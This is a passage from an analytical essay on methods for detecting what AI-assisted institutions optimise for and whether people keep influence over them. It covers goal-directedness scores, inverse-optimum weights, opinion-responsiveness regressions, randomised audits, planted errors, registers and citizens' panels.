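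MEG = the highest value, over all β, of the average of [ln p(d) − ln(1/n)]

where the average is over the decisions the system actually makes. With a series of decisions, the bracketed terms add up.

In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, and one side has cheese. U is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose the mouse heads for the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting β is ln 2, which makes the model predict 80%. The average of ln p is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. For a coin flip it is ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always heads for the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that chooses at random scores 0.

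The same calculation works for an institution. Suppose a reviewer approves or denies requests for medical treatment. Half of the requests are for treatment the patient needs and, independently, half are for costly treatment. The reviewer denies 90% of the costly requests and 10% of the cheap ones, whether or not the patient needs the treatment.

Let the goal "avoid cost" assign +1 to denying a costly request or approving a cheap one, and −1 otherwise. The reviewer does what this goal recommends 90% of the time, so the score is 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 + 0.69 = 0.37. Let "meet need" assign +1 to approving a needed request or denying an unneeded one, and −1 otherwise. The reviewer's decisions match this goal only half the time, as coin flips would, so the score is 0. Evidence accumulates over decisions, so with a score of 0.37, ten typical decisions would be about 40 times as probable under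 "avoid cost" as under coin flips.

Nobody had to read the reviewer's instructions or software to reach this result. The method would suit the denials in Medicare's WISeR pilot if independent doctors recorded which patients needed the treatment.

### How the score can mislead

The result depends on how researchers define the goal. A reviewer who denied 90% of all requests would save more money than the one in the example but score 0 for "avoid cost", because the definition treats denying a cheap request as a mistake. If the definition treated only approving a costly request as a mistake, the original reviewer's score would fall from 0.37 to 0.18.

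Correlations can also produce a misleading score. Suppose that 80% of the costly requests are unneeded and 80% of the cheap ones are needed. A reviewer who still looks only at cost now makes the right decision for patients 74% of the time, and "meet need" scores 0.12. The score for "avoid cost" is higher, but a researcher who tested only "meet need" would wrongly conclude that the reviewer cared somewhat about patients.

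We also need to check whether the system is pursuing the goal or avoiding it. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the score measures how well the goal predicts behaviour in either direction.

When researchers don't know what the goal might be, they can search a family of utility functions and keep the one with the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in a small simulated world where an agent has to reach a target area without being blown off a cliff. When they made the target larger, the agent's score for reaching it fell, because more kinds of behaviour would have succeeded and success was weaker evidence of trying. (Similarly, if almost every hospital meets a target, meeting it is weak evidence of a hospital's goals.) But the search still found a goal with a high score, because the agent always went to the nearest part of the target. The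 narrower goal of reaching just those squares fitted its behaviour better than its real goal did.

A search through a large enough set of candidate goals will always find one that fits the system's behaviour. To rule out trivial answers, such as that a river's goal is to flow exactly where it flows, MacDermott and colleagues score only goals about outcomes, not goals about the system's own actions.

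Researchers may still confuse means with ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's decisions affect a final outcome only through an intermediate step, the system will appear at least as directed towards that step as towards the outcome. A hospital that raises its income only by recording more diagnoses would appear to be optimising for diagnoses at least as much as for income. Researchers can therefore find signs of a goal without waiting years for final outcomes, but the goal they find is less informative.

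Rajcic and Søgaard go further and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. We can't say whether the mouse wants this cheese, any cheese or just to stop being hungry, because all three goals predict the same run through the maze. They also point out that the method treats everything except the agent as a passive environment. When two mice compete, one may move away from the cheese as a bluff or because it has a poor sense of smell, and the other has to guess which. Modelling what each mouse believes about the other quickly takes too much computation. Similarly, an insurer's first denial could be an error or an opening move in a negotiation with the hospital.

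They are right that a score describes how well a model fits a system, not a fact about the system alone, but many practical questions only require comparing scores. For patients, it matters less whether the reviewer wants to save money this quarter or every quarter than that it scores 0.37 for cost and 0 for need. The problem of interacting agents is more serious here, because step 6 is about many institutions that respond to each other. Researchers could treat these institutions as one decision-maker, but they would first need evidence that this is a fair summary. The causal tests of Jørgensen and colleagues are meant to provide that evidence.

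### The values implicit in a tax system

Economists have used a similar method, called the inverse-optimum method, on governments for decades. They assume that a government's tax system balances the interests of people with different incomes exactly as the government wants, then calculate how much the government must value an extra dollar for each income group.

Isaak and Jessen (2023) explain in *A Simulation Method to Calculate Inverse-Optimum Social Marginal Welfare Weights* that if a tax system is optimal, the cost of giving a group one more euro must equal the value the government places on that group having it. Otherwise the government could do better by moving money between groups. The cost is usually not exactly one euro, because people change how much they work when their taxes change.

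*Measuring economic efficiency using inverse-optimum weights* (Hendren, 2020) estimated these costs from all US income tax returns for 2012 and existing estimates of how people respond to taxes. Cutting taxes for high earners by $1 costs the government about $0.65, because lower rates lead them to report more income, which the government then taxes. Giving low earners an extra $1 through the earned income tax credit, which tops up low wages, costs about $1.15, because some people adjust their earnings to get more of the credit. A government that considers this system ideal must therefore value $1 for the poorest about 1.77 times as much as $1 for the richest (1.15 ÷ 0.65).

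No politician chose the figure of 1.77, and it depends on estimates that could be wrong. If a $1 tax cut for high earners cost $0.85, the ratio would be 1.35. This is the IRL problem again, since the same tax rates could come from a government that cares a lot about the poor or from one that misjudges how people respond to taxes.

The method can also give results that the decision-makers might reject. Before each election in the Netherlands, all the major parties give the planning bureau CPB detailed tax and benefit proposals (Zoutman, Jacobs and Jongen). *Revealed social preferences of Dutch political parties* (Jacobs, Jongen and Zoutman, 2017) uses these proposals and finds that every party gave middle incomes more weight than the poor, and gave the rich a weight close to zero. A party that campaigns for the poor would presumably not endorse that ranking. But the paper also finds a strong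 bias towards the status quo, so the weights may partly reflect a reluctance to change an old system.

The method's main weakness as a way to detect goals is that the values it implies may not be ones anyone chose. Suppose a health service could use an extra £100,000 to give city patients five more years of healthy life or rural patients two. If it leaves its budget as it is, the method implies that it values a rural year 2.5 times as much as a city year. The service may hold that value, perhaps to keep remote clinics open, or nobody may ever have compared the two figures. Lockwood and Weinzierl applied the method to US taxes from 1979 to 2010 in *Positive and Normative Judgments Implicit in U.S. Tax Policy* and concluded that learning moral values this way is less straightforward than economists might hope.

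The implied weights are still useful for questioning decision-makers. A health service that learned of the weight of 2.5 could defend it, change it or explain why the calculation is wrong. If AI tools began to set the budget, a sudden change in the implied weights would be worth investigating even if nobody fully trusted the numbers.

### Whose opinions predict policy?

In 2014 the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page used a different method to find out whom the US government serves. They used data that Gilens had collected on 1,779 policies that pollsters asked about between 1981 and 2002. For each one, Gilens estimated support among people at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income, and recorded whether the government adopted the policy within four years. The basic equation is

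policy = α + β × support + error

Here β measures responsiveness, or how much an increase in a group's support raises the chance of adoption. (It is unrelated to the β in the formula for MEG.) α measures how likely adoption is regardless of support. Including several groups in the equation is meant to show which group's support matters after accounting for the others'. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence.

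This became one of the best-known findings in political science, but the data may not be able to support it. Bashir (2015) stresses in *Testing Inferences about American Politics* that the finding concerns causes, and that rich and average Americans mostly want the same policies. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, found that majorities of the two groups agreed on 89.6% of the policies. Of the 185 on which they disagreed, the rich got their way on 53%, which isn't significantly different from half. The rich did better at getting new policies passed. The government adopted 37% of the policies that only the rich favoured, compared with 26% of those that only the middle favoured.

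*How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns, 2026) found a subtler problem. To separate the groups, Gilens analysed only policies on which the groups' support differed by more than ten percentage points. This can create Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each part of the data disappears when the parts are combined.

Among policies that the rich like more than the poor do, those with more support from the poor are more likely to be adopted. The same is true among policies that the poor like more. But policies that the rich like more tend to have less support from the poor and are also more likely to be adopted, so combining the two groups makes the poor's support seem not to matter.

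Enns tested this with simulated data in which he knew how much influence each group had. The table shows the estimated responsiveness to each group.

| Data and method | 10th percentile | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Real data, Gilens's method | 0.02 | 0.46 |
| Simulated equal influence, Gilens's method | −0.01 | 0.49 |
| Real data, corrected for the paradox | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Simulated influence of the rich only, corrected | 0.31 | 0.32 |

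The first two rows are nearly the same, so Gilens's result is what we would expect even if both groups had equal influence. The last two rows are also nearly the same, though they use slightly different corrections, so the corrected result is what we would expect even if the poor had no influence. Enns concludes that the data can't show which income group the government responds to. The data do suggest that it responds to the public as a whole, even after accounting for the positions of business groups.

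The data also don't cover the very rich. A family at the 90th percentile earned about $155,000 in 2022, roughly what two teachers in Bakersfield, California, might earn together. In an exchange with Enns on his blog, *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires”* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman said it still seemed to him that rich people rule, in the sense that they have more influence, though not all of it. One reader raised what may be a bigger problem, which is that pollsters mostly ask about policies already under discussion, so if a group could keep a proposal off the agenda, that influence wouldn't show up in the data.

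*Unequal Responsiveness and Government Partisanship in Northwest Europe* (2023) followed Gilens's strategy in Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden, and found that policy matched the preferences of affluent citizens best in all four. Enns's criticism may apply there too, because repeating Gilens's comparison in more countries also repeats any flaw in it.

### Repeating the test as AI use grows

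The same equation could help test whether AI tools weaken the link between what people want and what governments do. If β fell after officials began to rely on the tools, policy would be following public opinion less closely. If α rose for some kinds of proposal, such as those that are easy to quantify, the government would be adopting them more often whatever the public thought, which would look more like a goal of the system's own.

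As with hospital billing, the better comparison would be between agencies or cities that have adopted a tool and similar ones that have not yet done so. Comparing a whole country before and after AI arrived would not be enough, because much else changes at the same time.

Detecting a change would take many decisions. The rich and the middle disagreed on 185 policies, or about eight a year. Suppose the rich's success rate rose from 53% to 65%. For an 80% chance of detecting this by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 260 disagreements from before the change and 260 from after it. At about eight a year, the second set alone would take about 31 years to collect.

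Researchers could get an answer much sooner by studying states and cities, which make many more decisions. They could also use votes instead of polls. Enns cites a study by Brunner, Ross and Washington that compared Californian legislators' votes on 77 issues with how rich and poor neighbourhoods voted on the same proposals. It didn't find that poorer people were less well represented. Votes on actual proposals are less vague than answers to poll questions, but they exist only for proposals that reached the ballot.

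Enns also recommends field experiments and audit studies, in which researchers send officials nearly identical requests from different kinds of people. Auditing AI tools this way could be cheap. Researchers could submit the same objection to a planning office's software twice, once in a lawyer's words and once in a teenager's, and see whether both versions appear in the summary that officials read.

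### Pushing an outcome off course

All these methods can mistake a coincidence for a goal if conditions never change. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions might help, because a true goal should still predict behaviour in new conditions, whereas a spurious one should fail. They leave this to future work. For institutions, the idea leads to a disturbance test, in which researchers push an outcome off course and see whether the system restores it.

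In the reviewer example, when costly treatments are mostly unneeded, a reviewer who is avoiding cost and one who is meeting need will make similar decisions. If the price of those treatments fell sharply, the reviewer avoiding cost should start to approve them, while the one meeting need should keep denying them. A single price change could therefore show which goal the reviewer has.

By studying a group of institutions, researchers can measure how much of an imposed change the system undoes. Suppose insurers stop paying extra for one common diagnosis, which should cut some hospitals' income by 4%. A year later, those hospitals' income is only 1% lower than that of similar hospitals the change didn't affect, so they have made up three-quarters of the loss.

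How the hospitals recovered the income matters as much as how much they recovered. If the number of other profitable diagnoses jumped while patients' test results stayed the same, the hospitals were probably protecting their income through billing. If they treated more patients, the goal may still have been income, but the public got more care. If their income had stayed 4% lower, that would be some evidence against an income goal, or at least against their ability to pursue one.

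The best evidence that a system as a whole has a goal would be a different institution restoring an outcome after the first one stops producing it. Suppose a state stops its courts from using a bail score, and the number of people in jail before trial falls. Over the next two years the number climbs back, because prosecutors have started to use a tool that recommends more serious charges, and judges set higher bail for those charges. Removing the bail score would have achieved little, and an audit of the courts alone would have missed the reason.

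An outcome can also recover when the system isn't optimising for it. Regulators often step in when things are unusually bad, and unusually bad months tend to be followed by more ordinary ones whatever anyone does, so the comparison with unaffected institutions is essential. A test can also miss a real goal if it ends too soon. A tool trained on last year's records may keep denying a treatment that is now cheap until someone retrains it, and ending the test before then would make it look as if cost didn't matter.

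Researchers can't ethically make hospitals worse to see what happens, but many disturbances occur anyway, such as when courts strike down rules, suppliers have outages or insurers change their prices. Regulators could learn much more from their own reforms by introducing them at randomly chosen times in different places, much as Google switched its rerouting on and off on alternate days.

### What data the methods need, and who holds it

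| Method | Data needed | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness scores | Each decision, what the decision-maker knew, and what the other options would have led to | Hospitals, courts, lenders and their software suppliers |
| Inverse-optimum weights | Money or services received by each group, and how people respond to changes | Tax authorities, health services and, for Dutch parties' plans, CPB |
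| Opinion regressions | Support for specific proposals, whether each passed, and when officials began to use AI | Poll archives such as the Roper Center at Cornell University, and legislatures, though often nobody records the use of AI |
| Disturbance tests | Outcomes before and after a change, in affected and unaffected places, with dates of software updates | Institutions, regulators and software suppliers |

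For a single institution, much of the information needed to infer what a system is optimising for exists. The hardest part to obtain is what the other options would have led to, because a patient who was refused treatment can't show what the treatment would have done. MacDermott and colleagues say that researchers can't calculate maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) from past observations alone. Researchers have to be able to try different behaviour in the same environment, which is easy in a simulated maze but mostly impossible in a court.

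Studying a whole system would also mean linking records across institutions, which privacy law rightly makes difficult. It might be safer for each institution to calculate its own results and share only the totals. Totals would be enough to compare how hospitals and insurers respond to a price change, but not to find out whether the same people do badly in both a hospital and a court. Even linked records would tend to miss people who move often or use several names.

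Institutions also record some things much better than others. Nearly every hospital records what a treatment cost, but few record how much better the patient felt a year later. If researchers can test only the goals that appear in the records, they are likely to conclude that a system is optimising for money, even if an unrecorded goal would explain its decisions better.

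## Checking outcomes, human influence and public endorsement

Regulators can find out whether delegation is harming people without knowing what a system of institutions is optimising for. They can measure how patients and defendants fare, test whether people can still change a decision, and ask well-informed citizens what they think of the result.

### Outcomes the supplier doesn't control

In the clinic example from step 2, the scheduling tool's score kept rising after the clinic began to get worse. To notice such a decline, a clinic has to measure something outside the tool's objective, such as how patients feel a year later. The supplier shouldn't collect these figures or train the tool on them, because the tool might then learn to raise the measure without helping patients.

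Many US hospitals skip even simpler checks. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* reports that of 2,425 hospitals using predictive models, 61% tested accuracy on their own patients and 44% tested for bias. Rural hospitals and those in deprived areas did less testing than well-resourced ones. According to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, 58.1% of US hospitals monitored AI after introducing it in 2024, and most of those did not continuously check for changes that could make it less accurate. Local tests matter because advertised performance can be misleading. When outside researchers tested the sepsis tool that missed two-thirds of cases, it scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

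*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) deals with AI tools that label records for research, but two of its rules would suit any audit. One is to check the records that a tool didn't flag as well as those it did. A hospital that reviewed only the patients its software selected for extra care would learn how many didn't need it, but not how many sick patients the software had missed. The other is to hide the outcome from the auditor. In the paper's example, someone judging whether a job advert offers remote work might be swayed by seeing that the job pays well. Likewise, a doctor reviewing a decision to refuse treatment should not know whether the patient later got worse.

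Missed cases can be rare, so audits may need to be large. In one of the paper's tests, a pilot audit of 400 records found only four misses, too few to support a verdict. Auditing 1,500 records at 20 minutes each would take a doctor 500 hours, which a national regulator could spare but a rural hospital might not.

### Cases decided without the tool

An outcome audit can't show that a tool caused a change, since patients, for example, may have been getting sicker anyway. To find out, an institution can have people decide some randomly chosen cases without the tool.

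Some of the records needed for this comparison are missing, which is known as the selective labels problem. A lender learns whether someone repays a loan only if it approves the loan. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting this problem while advising a company that made small loans. The company could use repayment records to check who was right when an officer approved a loan that the software would have refused, but it had no such records when the officer refused a loan that the software would have approved. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that tests on approved applicants alone misrepresent how accurate and fair a lending algorithm is for everyone who applies.

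Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) prove in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that random assignment solves much of the problem. A bank could, for example, randomly divide 2,000 applications between officers working alone and officers using an AI tool.

| | Officers alone | Officers with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Approved | 600 | 650 |
| Approved and repaid | 540 | 580 |
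| Approved and defaulted | 60 | 70 |

Nobody knows how many of the refused applicants would have repaid. But because the bank divided the applications at random, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would repay. With the tool, 40 more people who would repay got loans, so the officers wrongly refused about 40 fewer. There were also ten more defaults. D'Amour points out that defaults mostly hurt the lender and wrongful refusals mostly hurt applicants, so they may disagree about whether the overall result is an improvement.

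Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to the Dane County bail trial. The judge's decision matched the risk tool's recommendation in 76% of hearings where the judge saw it and 70% of hearings where the judge didn't, so the 76% figure alone would overstate the judge's reliance on the tool. The recommendations did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. The tool alone would have done worse than the judge, partly because it recommended cash bail for more people who would not have offended or missed court.

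*Triage Score* (2026) uses a second randomised trial of the same tool, in Utah. Dyevre (2026) reviews this field in *Man and Machine* and concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

The main drawback of this check is that it needs many cases. Researchers need about 6,500 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in good outcomes from 80% to 78%, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a fall to 76% would take about 1,700 in each group. An institution that sent only one case in ten to people working alone would need about 3,500 of those cases and 32,000 others to detect the smaller fall, so small courts would have to pool their results. The institution also has to pay people to decide the comparison cases, but this would keep them in practice, which may be worth the money by itself if skills fade as the colonoscopy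 study suggests.

### Overrides, planted errors and appeals

A low override rate doesn't show whether anyone is checking a tool's output. A manager can find out by planting errors and counting how many the staff catch, as Dratsch and colleagues did with mammograms. Many airports test baggage screeners this way, using software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices. The pictures don't always look realistic, so it is unclear how well the results reflect screeners' ability to spot real weapons. In a hospital or court, someone would also have to stop each planted error before it harmed anyone. Testing staff on old cases with known answers is safer, though they may take more care if they recognise the test.

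Researchers can also study a tool's natural mistakes. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 dermatology physicians 16 questions each, then showed them an LLM's answers with citations. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In the 48 cases where a physician was right at first and the LLM was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 65% of the time. Physicians kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 cases when they thought a citation supported the LLM's wrong answer, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no support. The sample is small, but planted errors should probably include some that look well supported.

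Error rates like these depend heavily on which decisions researchers count. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested medical experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. They gave up a correct judgement after wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or 7%. This figure is not directly comparable with the 35% of cases in which Chanda and colleagues' physicians abandoned a right answer, because the 560 assessments include those in which the AI was right. As a share of all their decisions, those physicians switched from a right answer to a wrong one only 3% of the time.

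Appeals provide evidence from real decisions, but only about the people who appeal. The health policy organisation KFF found in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* that people appealed 11.5% of denials by private Medicare plans, and that the plans at least partly reversed 80.7% of those. Out of every 1,000 denials, about 93 were at least partly reversed and 885 were never appealed. If people appeal mainly when they have a strong case, most of the 885 could be correct. Independent doctors would have to review a sample of them to find out.

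KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports how often large insurers reversed denials on appeal in 2025. The rates were 67% in private Medicare plans, 47% in private Medicaid plans, which cover people with low incomes, and 43% in plans bought on the federal marketplace. Insurers didn't have to publish the number of appeals, so a rate of 0% could mean that every appeal failed or that there were none. The figures also don't separate decisions that involved AI from the rest.

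### Errors that institutions share

To find out whether institutions make the same mistakes, a regulator could give their tools the same test cases, as Bommasani and colleagues did with models in research. If four hospitals' tools fail on the same cases more often than chance would explain, those cases may be hard, so a doctor from each hospital should judge them all without a tool. If the four doctors fail on the same cases about as often as the tools do, the tools haven't made the problem worse.

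This check would be fairly cheap for a regulator that had access to the tools and a set of cases with reliable answers, but suppliers might resist giving access. A regulator can't use the same test for a hospital tool and a bail tool, so comparing errors across domains would require linked records about the same people.

### Measuring human influence

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a large study by Anthropic and outside researchers, measured whether conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, might weaken people's control over their own beliefs and actions. It defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. For example, someone who wants to protect a forest might ask an AI to draft a public comment, then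 submit the draft even though it doesn't express their position.

A transcript rarely reveals what a person values, so the study mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning the potential for a conversation to have one of these effects. Claude models rated 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential. Severe potential to distort someone's view of reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential to distort value judgements and severe potential to distort actions were both rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations.

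The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had written for them. They found these signs in 0.048% of conversations for beliefs, 0.018% for actions and none for value judgements. These figures are probably too low, because people who regret something may not return to tell the chatbot. Risk varied greatly by subject. It was at least moderate in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

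Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential a thumbs-up more often than average, so satisfaction scores would be a poor check on whether people endorse what AI does for them. Such conversations also became more common in this feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether Claude, its users or the kind of people who leave feedback had changed. The model's ratings of potential are also rough. They were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

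Conversations can show which judgements people hand over and whether they push back, but not whether a council changed its plan after receiving people's comments. Sharma and colleagues also distinguish situational disempowerment from living in a world that doesn't match one's values. A resident who fully understood a road plan, objected in their own words and was ignored would not count as disempowered. A society could therefore do well on this measure even if its institutions stopped responding to public objections.

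The study suggests the two might be connected because teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone, even if what the teams produce no longer reflects the people's values. Testing this would require following work through an institution, which single conversations with one company's chatbot don't allow.

Researchers could measure influence more directly by taking a random sample of objections to an institution's decisions, having independent reviewers pick out the well-founded ones, and counting how many of those changed the decision. Suppose 30% of well-founded objections changed a planning office's decisions before it began to use AI summaries and 15% did afterwards, while the rate at similar offices without AI summaries stayed at 30%. That would be good evidence that residents had lost influence. The main requirement would be the reviewers' time.

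### Public registers

Most of these checks require knowing which institutions use which tools, and when they started using them. UK central government departments must publish a record of each algorithmic tool that falls within the scope of a national standard. The register had 59 records in May 2025, according to *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), and 125 by April 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*. The government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* lets departments withhold information that would harm commercial interests or help people game a process. Both exemptions are reasonable, but they could hide what an auditor most needs to know, such as the quantity that a tool optimises.

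In *AI and the Public Sector*, a report for the campaigning organisation Open Rights Group, Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2026) argues that the UK public still doesn't know which tools officials use or whether officials have repurposed them. The report proposes that officials should need fresh approval to use a tool for a new purpose, that approvals for high-risk tools should expire, and that an independent authority should oversee public-sector AI.

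Open Rights Group's *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated* (2026) puts the number of public AI contracts at about 1,500, worth £3.35 billion. Comparing this directly with the 125 records would be unfair, because some contracts may not involve a tool the standard covers, and many public bodies don't have to publish records. But outsiders can't tell how much of the gap these reasons explain. Australia has had similar trouble with disclosure. ADM+S Centre's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reports that many departments' compulsory statements about AI are hard to find or uninformative.

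The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* describes an evaluation of how well the UK records increase public understanding and trust. Increasing understanding is a good aim for a register, but increasing trust is a doubtful one because a record that reveals a serious flaw ought to reduce trust.

Even a complete register wouldn't show whether the tools do harm. Sarkar and Faik (2026) argue in *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* that information about models and data leaves out the organisational pressures behind them. A register would still help with the other checks if each record gave the tool's objective, the model it is built on and the date of every major change. Researchers could then compare early and late adopters and see which institutions are likely to share errors.

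### Citizens' panels

Step 7 concerns what people would think if they understood the whole arrangement, and a citizens' panel can provide some evidence of this. Organisers choose members at random, give them time and balanced information, and let them question experts before they reach a judgement. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 citizens recommended changing the country's constitutional ban on abortion, and voters removed the ban in a referendum the following year. Two citizens' juries that considered AI in England in 2019 mostly put accuracy above explanations in healthcare, but not in recruitment or criminal justice.

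Those juries considered one use of AI at a time, so they could miss a bad combination, as in the example of the five tools that nobody wanted together. A panel could instead compare two similar towns, one of which relies heavily on AI tools. Members would see health outcomes, court decisions and appeals from both towns, and hear from residents. They would learn which town relies heavily on AI only after making a first judgement, which would reduce the influence of their existing opinions about AI.

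A panel of 100 has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so organisers would need several panels. They would also have to pay each member for a few weekends. Whoever selects the evidence has a lot of power over the result, so critics and users of the tools should both have a say in the selection. The suppliers' own AI should not write the summaries.

### Why detection may fail

Once an indicator affects an institution's reputation or income, the institution has a reason to improve the indicator rather than what it measures. If regulators treat a low override rate as a sign of careless checking, a manager can tell staff to override one output in ten. KFF points out that an insurer may have a high approval rate because it requires prior authorisation for many treatments that it almost always approves. To limit this, regulators can change their measures often or keep some of them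 secret, but the public can't use secret figures to hold anyone to account.

Regulators also tend to cover one domain each. A medical regulator and a court inspectorate could each find a small harm that doesn't seem worth acting on, without knowing that both harms fall on the same 2,000 people. Someone would need the legal authority to combine their findings.

If every hospital adopts a tool, none is left to compare with those using it. Hospitals can still compare the tool's results with cases that people decide without it, but only while those people can judge independently. A doctor who has used the tool for ten years may have come to decide as it does, which would hide its errors, or may have lost skill, which would make the tool look better than it is. Institutions therefore need to start setting aside cases for people to decide without the tool before adoption is complete, and to record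 how well people decide now.

People can find a problem without having the power to fix it. *Designing transparency for government AI* mentions two scandals that ended differently. In 2020, an algorithm that estimated grades for UK students who couldn't sit exams because of Covid favoured private schools. In England, the government abandoned it within days. Students had received their results on the same morning, and teachers' estimates were ready to replace the algorithm's. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which charged welfare recipients for false debts, continued for years despite complaints. Its victims received letters at different times, and each had to dispute the debt alone. Courts can help, but as Mackenzie-Gray Scott notes, a ruling against one system doesn't correct the same fault elsewhere.

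### What would count as a warning

A single bad result shouldn't count as a warning. If a regulator ran seven independent checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it would have about a 30% chance of at least one false alarm. A consistent pattern of bad results is much harder to explain by chance, especially if the regulator published its thresholds in advance.

| Check | Result that supports the worry | Result that counts against it |
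|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | Cases with the tool turn out worse than human-decided ones in at least two domains, while the tools' own scores improve | Cases with the tool turn out at least as well in every domain tested |
| Planted errors | Staff catch fewer each year | Staff keep catching most of them |
| Shared errors | Tools fail the same people more often than independent staff do | Tools share no more errors than staff do |
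| Influence | Fewer well-founded objections change decisions | At least as many change decisions |
| Panels | Most informed members reject the combined result | Most accept it, including people whom the tools often judge badly |
| Repair | Known harms continue long after regulators publish them | Institutions soon fix them |

The most worrying case would be one where outcomes get worse, people lose influence, panels reject the result, and institutions still don't fix the problems after everyone has seen the findings. Worse outcomes that institutions soon correct would be an ordinary policy failure. Good outcomes with falling influence would be harder to interpret, because people might be content with their institutions for now but less able to change them if outcomes got worse.

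Results in the right-hand column would count strongly against the worry only if the studies were large enough to detect a problem. For example, a trial with 500 cases in each group would miss a fall from 80% good outcomes to 78% almost nine times out of ten.
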